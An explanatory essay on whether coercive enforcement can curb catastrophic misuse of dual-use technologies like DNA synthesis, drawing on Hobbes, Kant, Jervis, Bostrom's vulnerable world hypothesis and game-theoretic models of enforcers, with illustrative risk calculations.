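# Enforcement by force and cooperation over dual-use technology

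## Cheap harm, voluntary interaction and enforcement by force

A dual-use technology is one that people can use both for peaceful purposes and to cause serious harm. One example is the chemical manufacture of DNA. A laboratory working on a vaccine sends a genetic sequence to a supplier and gets the finished strand by post. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen could order from the same firm, which would fill both orders on the same machines unless it screened them. Banning the machines would also end the vaccine work. The debate over such technologies is about whether force, or the threat of it, can stop the harmful uses while leaving people free to deal with one another as they like in everything else.

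The problem gets harder as dangerous technology gets cheaper. Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that works on emerging technologies, discusses this in *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of its book *Gaming the Future*. The chapter points out that a nuclear weapon takes a large organisation and special materials. Biotechnology, by contrast, is becoming more accessible. The gene-editing method CRISPR went from celebrated breakthrough to routine tool for students, and the chapter predicts that people could "soon" afford to print deadly proteins or cells at home, though it gives no date.

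Cost matters because it limits how many people have the means to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one person in a million would cause one if they could. If a thousand people have the means, the chance that any of them is such a person is about one in a thousand. If ten million have the means, there are probably about ten such people among them, even though the share of malicious people is the same. The real share is unknown, and people with laboratory training may differ from everyone else, so this calculation shows why wider access is a worry but not how large the risk is. Foresight Institute also concedes that governments, for now, have the greatest capacity to abuse biology deliberately. Governments have accidents too, as in 2015, when Dugway, a US military site, mistakenly sent live anthrax spores to laboratories in eight states.

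### What counts as voluntary

An interaction is voluntary if each party could refuse it without being attacked or threatened. In the updated version of *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann (2024) describes a voluntary action as one that leaves a player free to engage or not. She argues that people want different things and nobody knows whose values are right, but people mostly consent to what they expect to benefit from. Voluntary interactions therefore tend to make somebody better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement.

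Voluntary trades in dual-use technology can leave other people worse off. A DNA supplier and a customer who plans to commit murder can both agree to a sale, but the victims never get the chance to refuse. Anyone who values voluntary interaction for everybody, and not just for the buyer and seller, therefore has a reason to stop some voluntary trades.

Stopping them may require coercive enforcement, which means upholding a rule by force or the threat of it, from arrest and seizure to sabotage and military strikes. The enforcer can be a person, an agency, a state or a machine system. This creates the subject's central paradox, that protecting people's power to refuse may require an institution they cannot refuse.

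### Hobbes, Kant and the master who never interferes

The classic argument for accepting such an institution comes from Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), and it starts from how easily people can harm each other. Hobbes observed that people are roughly equal because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by scheming or by joining with others. Equal ability gives equal hope, so two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has reason to strike first. Even modest people have this reason, because a few others enjoy conquest for its own sake and would in time overwhelm anyone who only defended. Hobbes defined war as the known readiness to fight, so it can exist without actual fighting, and while it lasts nobody can count on keeping what they plant or build.

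Hobbes's solution is for people to give up the right to do whatever they like, provided everyone else does too. Giving it up alone would only expose them to attack. Promises can't guarantee that others will comply, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words", so people need a common power that can make them keep their word. On this account, force makes voluntary exchange possible. A farmer can hand over grain today for payment next month because someone will compel the buyer to pay. But nobody can restrain an enforcer powerful enough to overawe everyone, and Hobbes's argument for creating one doesn't make it safe.

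In the 1790s, Immanuel Kant defended enforcement by force on the basis of right, rather than fear as Hobbes had. He held that people have one innate right, to freedom, which he defined as independence from being constrained by another's choice, so far as that fits with the same freedom for everyone else under a universal law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy* explains, nobody ever had a right to unlimited freedom, so stopping a person from infringing someone else's freedom takes away nothing they had a right to. If one man blocks another's door, the officer who drags him off is "hindering a hindrance to freedom", and the first man loses only as much freedom as the second gains. Kant also argued that people may force others into civil society if they refuse to join it, as AIER, an American economic research institute, notes.

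Kant's argument justifies coercion only against someone who is actually hindering another's freedom. An enforcer that destroys a vaccine laboratory after mistaking it for a weapons laboratory has itself hindered freedom. Kant's permission to coerce therefore depends on telling the two uses of a technology apart, which dual use makes difficult.

Ripstein argues in *Authority and Coercion* that coercion, in Kant's sense, is not limited to threatened punishment. One person coerces another by taking away their means, using those means without consent, or making them serve ends they do not share. Rummaging through someone's home without consent is therefore coercive even if nothing gets broken. By that standard, an agency that inspects private laboratories is coercing people, and it must justify the inspections as well as any arrests.

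Ripstein gives the example of a slave with a kind master, who may have many options and never be whipped but is still unfree, because every choice remains at the master's discretion. He links this idea to the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose book *Republicanism* treats freedom as independence from that kind of discretion. Pettit calls the slave's condition domination, meaning that someone else has the power to interfere at will, whether or not they ever use it. An agency that could enter any laboratory in the world at its own discretion would dominate the people in them even in a year without a single raid.

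The objection allows enforcement under rules, provided that somebody can hold the enforcer to them. Kant is weak on this point because he exempted the head of state from coercion on the ground that nobody else can coerce him. James Madison, one of the designers of the US Constitution, recognized the problem more clearly. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* cites his view that a government must first be able to control the governed, and that the design must then "oblige it to control itself".

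### Different jobs for an enforcer

Deterrence means preventing an act by making its expected punishment outweigh its gain. Suppose a thief stands to gain $100 but faces a one-in-ten chance of a $2,000 fine. The expected fine is $200, twice his gain, so he will not steal if he weighs the two. An undeterrable actor is someone whom no threatened punishment would dissuade, such as an attacker who expects to die in the attack.

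Interception means stopping an act before it does harm, so it can work even on people who don't fear punishment. It fits Kant's argument fairly well, because on Ripstein's reading Kant's model of rightful coercion is a creditor who compels payment rather than someone who punishes non-payment. But interception needs a very high success rate. If the enforcer has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of the ten dangerous people in the earlier illustration, independently of the rest, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, the enforcer would need a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one.

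That pushes the enforcer to watch more people sooner. The intrusion is bearable for nuclear weapons, because the objects are large and ordinary people have no private reason to trade in uranium. But dangerous biology happens in small laboratories on general-purpose equipment. Foresight Institute, which dislikes surveillance, concludes that monitoring it would take "almost unimaginable surveillance levels".

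Under community enforcement, people punish a violator without force, by refusing to cooperate with him. Under specialised enforcement, the punishment comes from an enforcer appointed and equipped for the purpose, such as a police force. Although Hobbes stressed the need for force, he relied on community enforcement too. He argued that a society formed for mutual defence would admit someone who declares it reasonable to break his covenants only by mistake, and that such a person cannot count on that mistake. Employers do something similar today when they refuse to hire a person known for breaking contracts, which Foresight Institute calls "a powerful cultural technology". Shunning works on people who will need others' cooperation later. It does little to deter someone planning a single catastrophic act, although suppliers can refuse to sell him what he needs to prepare for it.

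The situation is different between states, because no police force stands above them. Hobbes saw kings "in the state and posture of Gladiators", with weapons pointed and eyes fixed on one another, though he thought the result less miserable than war among individuals because kings protect their subjects' work. Collective security is an arrangement short of a world sovereign, in which states agree to respond together to a threat against any of them. Duettmann (2025), in *Skim the Manual*, finds an early form in the Peace of Westphalia of 1648. The treaty bound guarantor powers, which were armed states with their own interests, to aid injured parties.

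### Jervis's two variables

States that want only to be left alone can still end up threatening each other. The standard explanation comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that many of the steps by which one state makes itself safer make others less safe. A householder who bars his windows alarms only burglars, but a British navy large enough to protect British shipping could also raid any coast and cut off any colony.

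States have lived with this partly because they are harder to destroy than people are to kill. Jervis reasoned that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to attack at the slightest provocation instead of waiting to see what the other side does. If the means of mass harm become cheap, states will be easier to destroy, and their position will be closer to that of Hobbes's individuals.

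The severity of the trap depends on two variables. The first is the offence-defence balance, or how costly it is to attack compared with defending. Jervis splits this into two questions: whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, and whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. The first question matters mostly for arms races and the second for crises. The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive weapons and postures from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm without frightening others, and observers can recognise an aggressor by what it buys. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

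| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races, and strong reasons to strike first | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often all be secure; closest to most of history |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable |

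Leaders' beliefs about weapons matter as much as the weapons themselves. Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case because its leaders thought that attack had a big advantage. They were wrong, and Jervis holds that the same weapons, properly understood, would have put them in the doubly stable case. Nobody can defend a city against nuclear weapons, yet he treats their effect as equivalent to an advantage for defence, since an attacker would be destroyed in turn. This deterrence depends on knowing who attacked and on the attacker having something to lose. Both conditions may fail for an anonymous group with a pathogen.

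Jervis thinks statesmen have long been too pessimistic about whether weapons can be sorted into offensive and defensive. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, for example, said that it depends on which end of the weapon you are looking at. Jervis grants that there is no clean definition, but points out that a fixed fortress cannot invade anybody. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which for a time left each side better able to defend than to attack.

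At first glance, DNA synthesis scores badly on both of Jervis's variables. The same equipment serves beneficial and harmful uses, and releasing a pathogen could cost far less than protecting a population from it. But Jervis's framework fits only loosely, because he was writing about armies that take territory, while a pathogen takes none and may spread back to whoever released it. The variables can also change. Faster vaccines would shift the balance towards defence without the use of force.

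### From the atomic bomb to *Gaming the Future*

The atomic bomb gave the question its modern form. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which failed. Only states could build the weapon, so for decades the argument was mostly about states. K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) added the prospect of machines that build things atom by atom, and Foresight Institute credits the book with the idea of "active shields", deployed systems that detect attacks and react to them. In his vulnerable world hypothesis, Nick Bostrom later asked what would happen if some invention made mass destruction easy.

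*Gaming the Future*, by Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson, describes two dangers. The first, "small kills all", is that ever fewer people can cause ever greater destruction, until one person among billions has both the wish and the means to kill everyone. The second comes from the obvious remedy, a single global power that watches everyone and eliminates threats. Foresight Institute argues that such a power would also consist of individuals, any of whom might be malicious, and that their reach would be far greater. It would attract people who want power for bad reasons, and decent officials would become targets for extortion. If the power destroyed itself, nobody would be left outside it to carry on, a point the chapter takes from the economist Robin Hanson.

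The transition to a single world power may be as dangerous as living under one. States that expect a rival to take over the world have a reason to attack while they still can. Foresight Institute, discussing advanced AI, adds that this holds even if the takeover is impossible, as long as those states believe it will happen.

No world government exists to test these arguments on, and the alternative's record is not reassuring either. Foresight Institute itself attributes the survival of a world with several nuclear powers partly to luck and to individuals such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disregarded a false warning of incoming American missiles in 1983. Since both options are dangerous, three questions need evidence: whether force stops the people and states most likely to do great harm, how an enforcer changes once it has the surveillance and weapons it needs, and what could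 replace such an enforcer.

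## Thought experiments that favour strong enforcement

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most detailed argument for a very strong enforcer. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

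Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, and no global institution can reliably solve problems in which states' vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

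### Easy nukes and safe first strikes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb based on it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and so spread the secret himself. If he had convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the government would have had to close university departments without giving the reason. The banned physicists would have speculated about the reason until some of them worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery on their own.

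The government could have tried to control the ingredients instead. Civilisation needs metal, but police could confiscate glass and batteries. Shards of glass would still lie around for years, and some people would hide their batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers still destroy many cities, the survivors give up glass and electricity, and the authorities execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, society breaks down until nobody can build a bomb.

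Ending civilisation in this story takes hundreds of people acting separately, and Bostrom thinks that hundreds would, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. The easier attacks are, the less destructive each one has to be to endanger the world. Most cities would probably survive if a small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions.

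In Bostrom's other main case, the "safe first strike", leaders with ordinary motives might start a nuclear war. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and strike back, many of them on submarines, so neither side could expect to win by attacking first. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track, that weapons had been easier to destroy in their silos, and that nobody could detect a launch in time. Whichever side struck first would then have come through largely unharmed, and leaders might have attacked out of fear of the other side. The scenario is a nuclear version of Jervis's doubly dangerous world.

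Bostrom sorts such dangers, which he calls vulnerabilities, into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might stabilise it, in Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing, plus global governance where some states refuse to police |
| **2a** | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use a hugely destructive capability | Safe first strike | Global governance |
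| **2b** | Very many actors have reasons to do slightly harmful things that add up to devastation | A much more severe global warming | Global governance, usually with ordinary regulation at home |
| **0** | People use a technology in good faith and it turns out to carry a hidden, devastating risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, in some cases |

### Why weaker measures are not enough

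Bostrom sees some use in secrecy, material controls and deterrence, but argues that none of them works against every black ball. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the idea. Controls on materials work for uranium but not for glass. Deterrence fails against undeterrable actors, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual". Stopping all technological development would prevent black balls, but Bostrom considers permanent stagnation itself a catastrophe. He does favour holding back particular lines of work, such as enriching uranium with lasers.

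Changing people's motives helps less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk from a Type 1 technology by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows in advance whether it would take one user or thousands to devastate civilisation, and he treats each factor of ten in that number as about equally likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that 8,000 people would use the technology, and that the number of users it takes to devastate civilisation lies somewhere between 1 and 8,000. Cutting the number of users to 4,000 saves civilisation only if the number it takes is between 4,000 and 8,000. On a logarithmic scale, that interval is about 8 per cent of the whole range (log 2 ÷ log 8,000).

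That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Policing would have to be extremely reliable at stopping individuals, including those who can't be deterred. Global governance would be needed because one country that declined to police its citizens could be the source of a pandemic that kills billions worldwide. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it declined out of respect for privacy and was otherwise well run. Global governance would also have to deal with the safe first strike, which domestic policing doesn't help prevent and may make more dangerous. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

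### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to software that classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

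Bostrom wrote in 2019 that if the yearly cost fell to about $140 per person, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of its output. That is true of today's population and output. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion in July 2026, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts it at 8.3 billion. Monitoring 8.3 billion people would cost about $1.16 trillion a year. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output this year of $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, so the cost would be 0.92 per cent of output. Adjusted for price differences between countries, output is $222.8 trillion and the share is 0.52 per cent. In 2019, when there were about 7.7 billion people, the cost would have been 1.2 per cent of output at market rates, so his claim held only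 on the adjusted measure.

But the $140 is a threshold, not an estimate of what a working system would cost. Bostrom gives no breakdown for devices, networks or staff. One per cent of world output per person is now about $152, so his figure is roughly what the world would spend per person if it put 1 per cent of its income into surveillance.

Bostrom also argues that the system might have to be in place before the danger appears. A laboratory could publish a result, and a blogger could explain a week later how anyone might use it to kill millions, leaving hours or days to respond. He therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", with a risk that someone switches the system on.

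Bostrom writes that he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments about policing and global governance, and that he has said almost nothing about the drawbacks of either because they are already well known. He claims only that the hypothesis adds one more reason in favour of both, and that this reason is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

### How reliable the policing would have to be

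Bostrom asks for "extremely high reliability" without giving a number. The reliability needed depends on how many people have access to the technology and how likely each is to cause a catastrophe with it. Suppose one million people have access and each has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of causing a catastrophe. That makes 0.1 expected catastrophes a year, or five in 50 years. If people act independently, the chance of getting through 50 years with none is e^−5, or about 0.7 per cent.

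For that chance to reach 99 per cent, the expected number of successful attempts over the 50 years must fall to −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. Since five attempts are expected, the enforcer must intercept about 99.8 per cent of them. The required interception rate changes a great deal with the assumed yearly chance, as the next table shows for the same million people.

| Invented yearly chance per person | Expected attempts in 50 years | Chance of no catastrophe without interception | Interception needed for a 99% chance of none |
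|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 50 | Practically zero | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10 million | 5 | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.5 | 61% | 98% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.05 | 95% | 80% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.005 | 99.5% | None |

The cases in the top rows require something like the Panopticon, while ordinary police work might be enough for the fourth. Nobody knows which row describes the real world.

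Sotos, a physician, generalised this calculation in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) while trying to explain why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations. In his model, *E* people each have the means to end civilisation and a yearly chance *P* of trying, and the first attempt succeeds. The chance that civilisation survives *y* years is then (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), which gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. For the million people above, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million, the median is about seven years.

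To get a realistic figure for *E*, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. About 1.6 million people had written at least one, and about 180,000 had written five or more. If all 180,000 were able to end civilisation, and each had a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so each year, civilisation's median survival time would be about 39 years. Sotos thinks that a few new discoveries could quickly raise *E* to 10,000. With the same yearly chance per person, the risk of civilisation ending would reach 1 per cent after about ten years.

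These figures are much weaker than they look. Being able to write a paper on genetics is very different from being able to make a pathogen and spread it worldwide, and Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms today than his search found. He has no data for *P*. His model also leaves out near misses, after which people would presumably take precautions. The model is useful for showing that risk depends on access multiplied by intent, so a tenfold increase in the number of capable people cancels a tenfold fall in the chance that any one of them attacks. Sotos says it is unknown whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could reduce *P* to zero, and he recommends investing in defence.

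The result also depends on what counts as the end. Sotos reports that an earlier model, by Cooper in 2013, gave humanity an average of 8,000 years. Cooper assumed a population of 10 billion, in which each person has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half of everyone. That implies about a thousand releases in the first year. But Cooper counted humanity as extinct only when fewer than 4,000 people were left, and a small population contains few attackers, so most of the 8,000 years would come after a collapse.

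A police force that intercepts nearly every attempt also has to deal with false alarms. Suppose, again as an illustration, that one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is a plotter, or 8,000 people, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. It would catch 7,920 plotters but also flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for every plotter caught. With easy nukes, the 80 plotters it missed could each destroy a city.

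Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up "a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter". This detector flags ten times as many innocent people per plotter. To match his ratio, it would have to wrongly flag only 0.01 per cent of innocent people.

False alarms do less harm if they lead to questioning by an officer rather than prison. If the detector raised 8 million false alarms a day and officers spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 170,000 officers on eight-hour shifts, which the world could easily afford. But questioning a real plotter also warns him, so more attacks would probably succeed with this gentler response.

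### How many people would use such power

These calculations all need an estimate of how many people would choose mass destruction if they could. Bostrom calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable group, but he offers no measurement. His best real examples are Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al-Qaeda. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. These examples show that some organised groups want to cause mass destruction, but not how common such people are.

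Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, concludes that worldwide surveillance is not a good idea as things stand. She argues that few people want a global catastrophe. Some groups would cause one as a means to another goal, but governments may be able to bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer, and she expects them to be less competent and less well connected. She adds that disasters on this scale have not happened, even though causing one already looks fairly easy. Either it is harder than it looks, or the people who want to cause one are less able than we fear, or existing precautions work better than we think.

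Even if only one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction, that would be 8,000 people, so rarity alone doesn't answer Bostrom. Competence is a better objection, because an attacker needs the ability as well as the wish. This gives good reason to doubt that the number of geneticists, 180,000, is a fair measure of the danger today. But the objection weakens as a technology gets easier to use, and in the easy nukes case almost anyone is competent enough. The reassuring record also comes from a period when the most destructive weapons were hard to make.

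Reducing the number of would-be destroyers also helps more than Bostrom's 5 to 10 per cent suggests. His estimate fits cases where catastrophe is nearly certain. In the illustration with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million, halving that chance lowers the risk over 50 years from 99.3 to 91.8 per cent, a cut of about 8 per cent. If the yearly chance is 1 in a billion, halving it lowers the risk from 4.9 to 2.5 per cent, a cut of almost half. Efforts to keep people from wanting mass destruction are therefore worth most in a world that is only slightly vulnerable, where the case for total surveillance is weakest.

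Surveillance might itself increase the number of would-be destroyers. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that tyranny produces many of the people who would welcome the end of civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance creeps towards totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so makes the world more vulnerable. Reducing tyranny would then make everyone safer, although he doesn't expect it to eliminate would-be destroyers.

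Ćirković's main evidence is a novel, and it is mixed, because the heroine's chief collaborator is an American billionaire whom radical environmentalism, not tyranny, turned against humanity. Ćirković gives no estimate of how many people tyranny radicalises. Surveillance that intercepts a share *q* of attempts but multiplies the number of attempts by *m* reduces successful attacks only when *m* × (1 − *q*) is less than 1. A system that intercepts half of all attempts does not reduce successful attacks if it doubles the number of attempts. One that intercepts 99.8 per cent would have to multiply attempts by more than 500 to increase successful attacks. The vicious circle is therefore a serious objection to mediocre surveillance but a weak one to nearly perfect surveillance, which nobody has built.

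Surveillance doesn't always lead to tyranny. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, remarks that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about the typical citizen, and he is surprised by how little harm such companies seem to have done. He wonders whether people could design surveillance that suppresses catastrophic risks and protects liberty at least as well as today's arrangements do. But Apple, as he says, has no power of life and death over him, whereas freedom officers can send armed police.

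### What an imagined case can establish

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, the people and governments are the same as ours, but one fact of physics is different and makes nuclear weapons easy to build. Secrecy, material controls and deterrence all fail. If the scenario is coherent, these measures won't always be enough, even though they have been so far. It follows that the world's survival since 1945 is partly due to the difficulty of enriching uranium, and not only to good government.

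The story is not evidence of how likely a black ball is. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with governments as weak as they are now. He thinks many people who work in technology assume the friendly view without arguing for it. He also doubts that anyone could test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both are about all possible future technologies. Whether a technology is ruinous also depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes.

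Nielsen argues that the lack of accidental ruin so far doesn't show that the world is friendly. Very few of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, but people who understand the science can search for the dangerous ones directly. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns even in carbon dioxide, so anyone who learned enough chemistry to make some oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry, but the example illustrates how a civilisation could live safely for a very long time and still be one discovery from destruction.

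Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor because inventors don't draw technologies at random. He argues that each technology grows out of others through steps that engineers can trace, so researchers could map possible technologies in advance and avoid developing the dangerous ones. But a map of dangerous technologies would also help anyone looking for one, which is Szilard's dilemma again. Nielsen believes something like this has already happened with artificial intelligence, where early warnings seem to have inspired several founders of the leading companies.

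Bostrom imagines the remedy as well as the danger. The freedom officers could be as malicious as anyone they watch, which is Foresight Institute's worry about any global power, but in his story they do their job because other people and machines monitor them effectively. Bostrom acknowledges that real systems might not work so well, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology could end political progress. His thought experiment can show that near-perfect policing would be enough to stop easy nukes, but not that any real institution would achieve it or keep using its power for that purpose.

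## Formal models of when force is needed

Bostrom wrote the freedom officers in his story to behave well. But in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, everyone in a model needs a reason for what they do, including the enforcer. The standard model of cooperation has no enforcer, so it is a good test of how well people can cooperate without force.

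In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets R if both cooperate and a smaller payoff, P, if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets T, which is more than R, and the other gets less than P. In a single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both cheat and get P instead of R.

If they meet repeatedly, each can punish the other by withdrawing cooperation. Suppose each cooperates until the other cheats, and then never cooperates again. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a player puts on the next round compared with this one. It is low for players who are impatient or who may never meet again. Cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating is worth T now and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d) in total. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if

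d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the invented payoffs R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the threshold is 0.5, so cooperation can last if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. A technology that makes attacks more profitable raises T. At T = 20 the threshold is about 0.89, which many players would fail to meet. Force can offset this larger temptation. If an enforcer catches a cheat half the time and imposes a sanction of 30, the expected sanction of 15 cuts the payoff from cheating from 20 to 5 and brings the threshold back to 0.5.

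This calculation assumes that the victim always learns who cheated, even when the enforcer doesn't. If the victim also finds out only half the time, the threshold is 0.67 with the sanction and 0.94 without it. Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who each expect the other to cheat will keep cheating however patient they are.

The model assumes that the victim can respond to an attack by withdrawing cooperation, so it fails if the first attack destroys the victim. The attacker's incentive then depends on how much he gets per round once the victim is gone. If that is more than R, perhaps because he takes over the victim's property, no value of d is high enough to deter him. A higher d makes the attack more attractive, because he gives more weight to future rounds. Only a third party can punish him afterward, and saving the victim requires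 intercepting the attack.

The model also fails for an undeterrable actor who expects to die in the attack, because his d is close to zero.

### Shunning against specialists

Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020), compare community enforcement with specialised enforcement in a larger group. In one version, every member is a producer, who chooses how much to contribute to projects that benefit everybody else. In the other, one member is an enforcer instead, who can hurt a producer, which also leaves him worse off. Nobody contributes or punishes out of goodwill. In the basic model, everyone sees everything the others do.

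Without an enforcer, the group's best threat is to stop contributing altogether as soon as anyone shirks. If a contribution of x gives each of k other people a benefit of f(x), the largest contribution this threat can sustain satisfies x = d·k·f(x).

With an enforcer, a producer will contribute up to the harm that punishment would do, so the largest contribution is x = g(y), where g(y) is the harm from y units of the enforcer's effort. The enforcer will exert effort up to y = k·f(x)·d/(1 − d), which is the value to him of everyone's later contributions. The division by 1 − d gives specialists an advantage, because a shirker avoids the effort of contributing in every round, whereas the enforcer exerts effort on the punishment only once.

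The next table applies these formulas to an invented group of five impatient people, with d = 0.1 and f(x) = √x.

| Arrangement | Contribution per producer | Payoff per producer | Enforcer's payoff | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five producers, shunning only** | 0.16 | 1.44 | None | 7.2 |
| **Four producers and a weak enforcer (1 unit of harm per unit of effort)** | 0.20 | 1.14 | 1.78 | 6.3 |
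| **Four producers and a strong enforcer (4 units of harm per unit of effort)** | 3.16 | 2.17 | 7.11 | 15.8 |

The weak enforcer adds less than the group loses when he stops producing. The strong one more than doubles the group's total, but he gets over three times as much as any producer because he benefits from the contributions without making any. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that, in general, a specialist enforcer raises cooperation if his punishments do enough harm relative to their cost, if the group is large enough, or if its members are patient enough.

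Combining a specialist enforcer with shunning can deter violators less than using the enforcer alone. When producers withdraw cooperation, the enforcer loses its benefits too, so he has less reason to punish. Each unit of benefit they withhold from the violator cuts the amount the enforcer is willing to spend on punishment by one unit. If each unit he spends does more than one unit of harm to the violator, a general withdrawal of cooperation weakens the total threat. The best arrangement in that case is a single harsh punishment, after which everyone goes back to cooperating. If the enforcer is less effective, some shunning helps, especially when people can exclude only the violator.

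Specialists also make the group less fragile. Without them, any lapse can trigger a general collapse of cooperation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite accounts of Somalia in which small offences grew into feuds or even wars between clans. With an enforcer, cooperation collapses only if a producer errs and the enforcer then fails to respond. If each error has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is about 1 in 10,000.

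Community enforcement gives the enforcer a reason to punish violators. If he fails to punish one, everybody stops contributing and he loses his income. In a hierarchy, each level of enforcers can punish the level below, so only the people at the top need to face this threat. The same threat can stop enforcers from robbing the producers if robbery is as easy to observe as a failure to punish.

That proviso is hard for an agency that works in secret to meet. The result also depends on the enforcer needing what the producers make. A government funded by oil revenue has less to fear from uncooperative citizens. The model also deals with offences that a group can survive, such as a DNA supplier saving money by not screening its orders. It therefore supports specialised enforcement of screening rules much better than it supports relying on punishment to prevent a single catastrophic attack.

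### The attacker's dilemma

After its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA said that it had to be lucky only once, while she had to be lucky always. Security analysts call this the defender's dilemma. But an attacker who needs secrecy can face the reverse problem, because he has to stay hidden at every step and the defender has to notice him only once.

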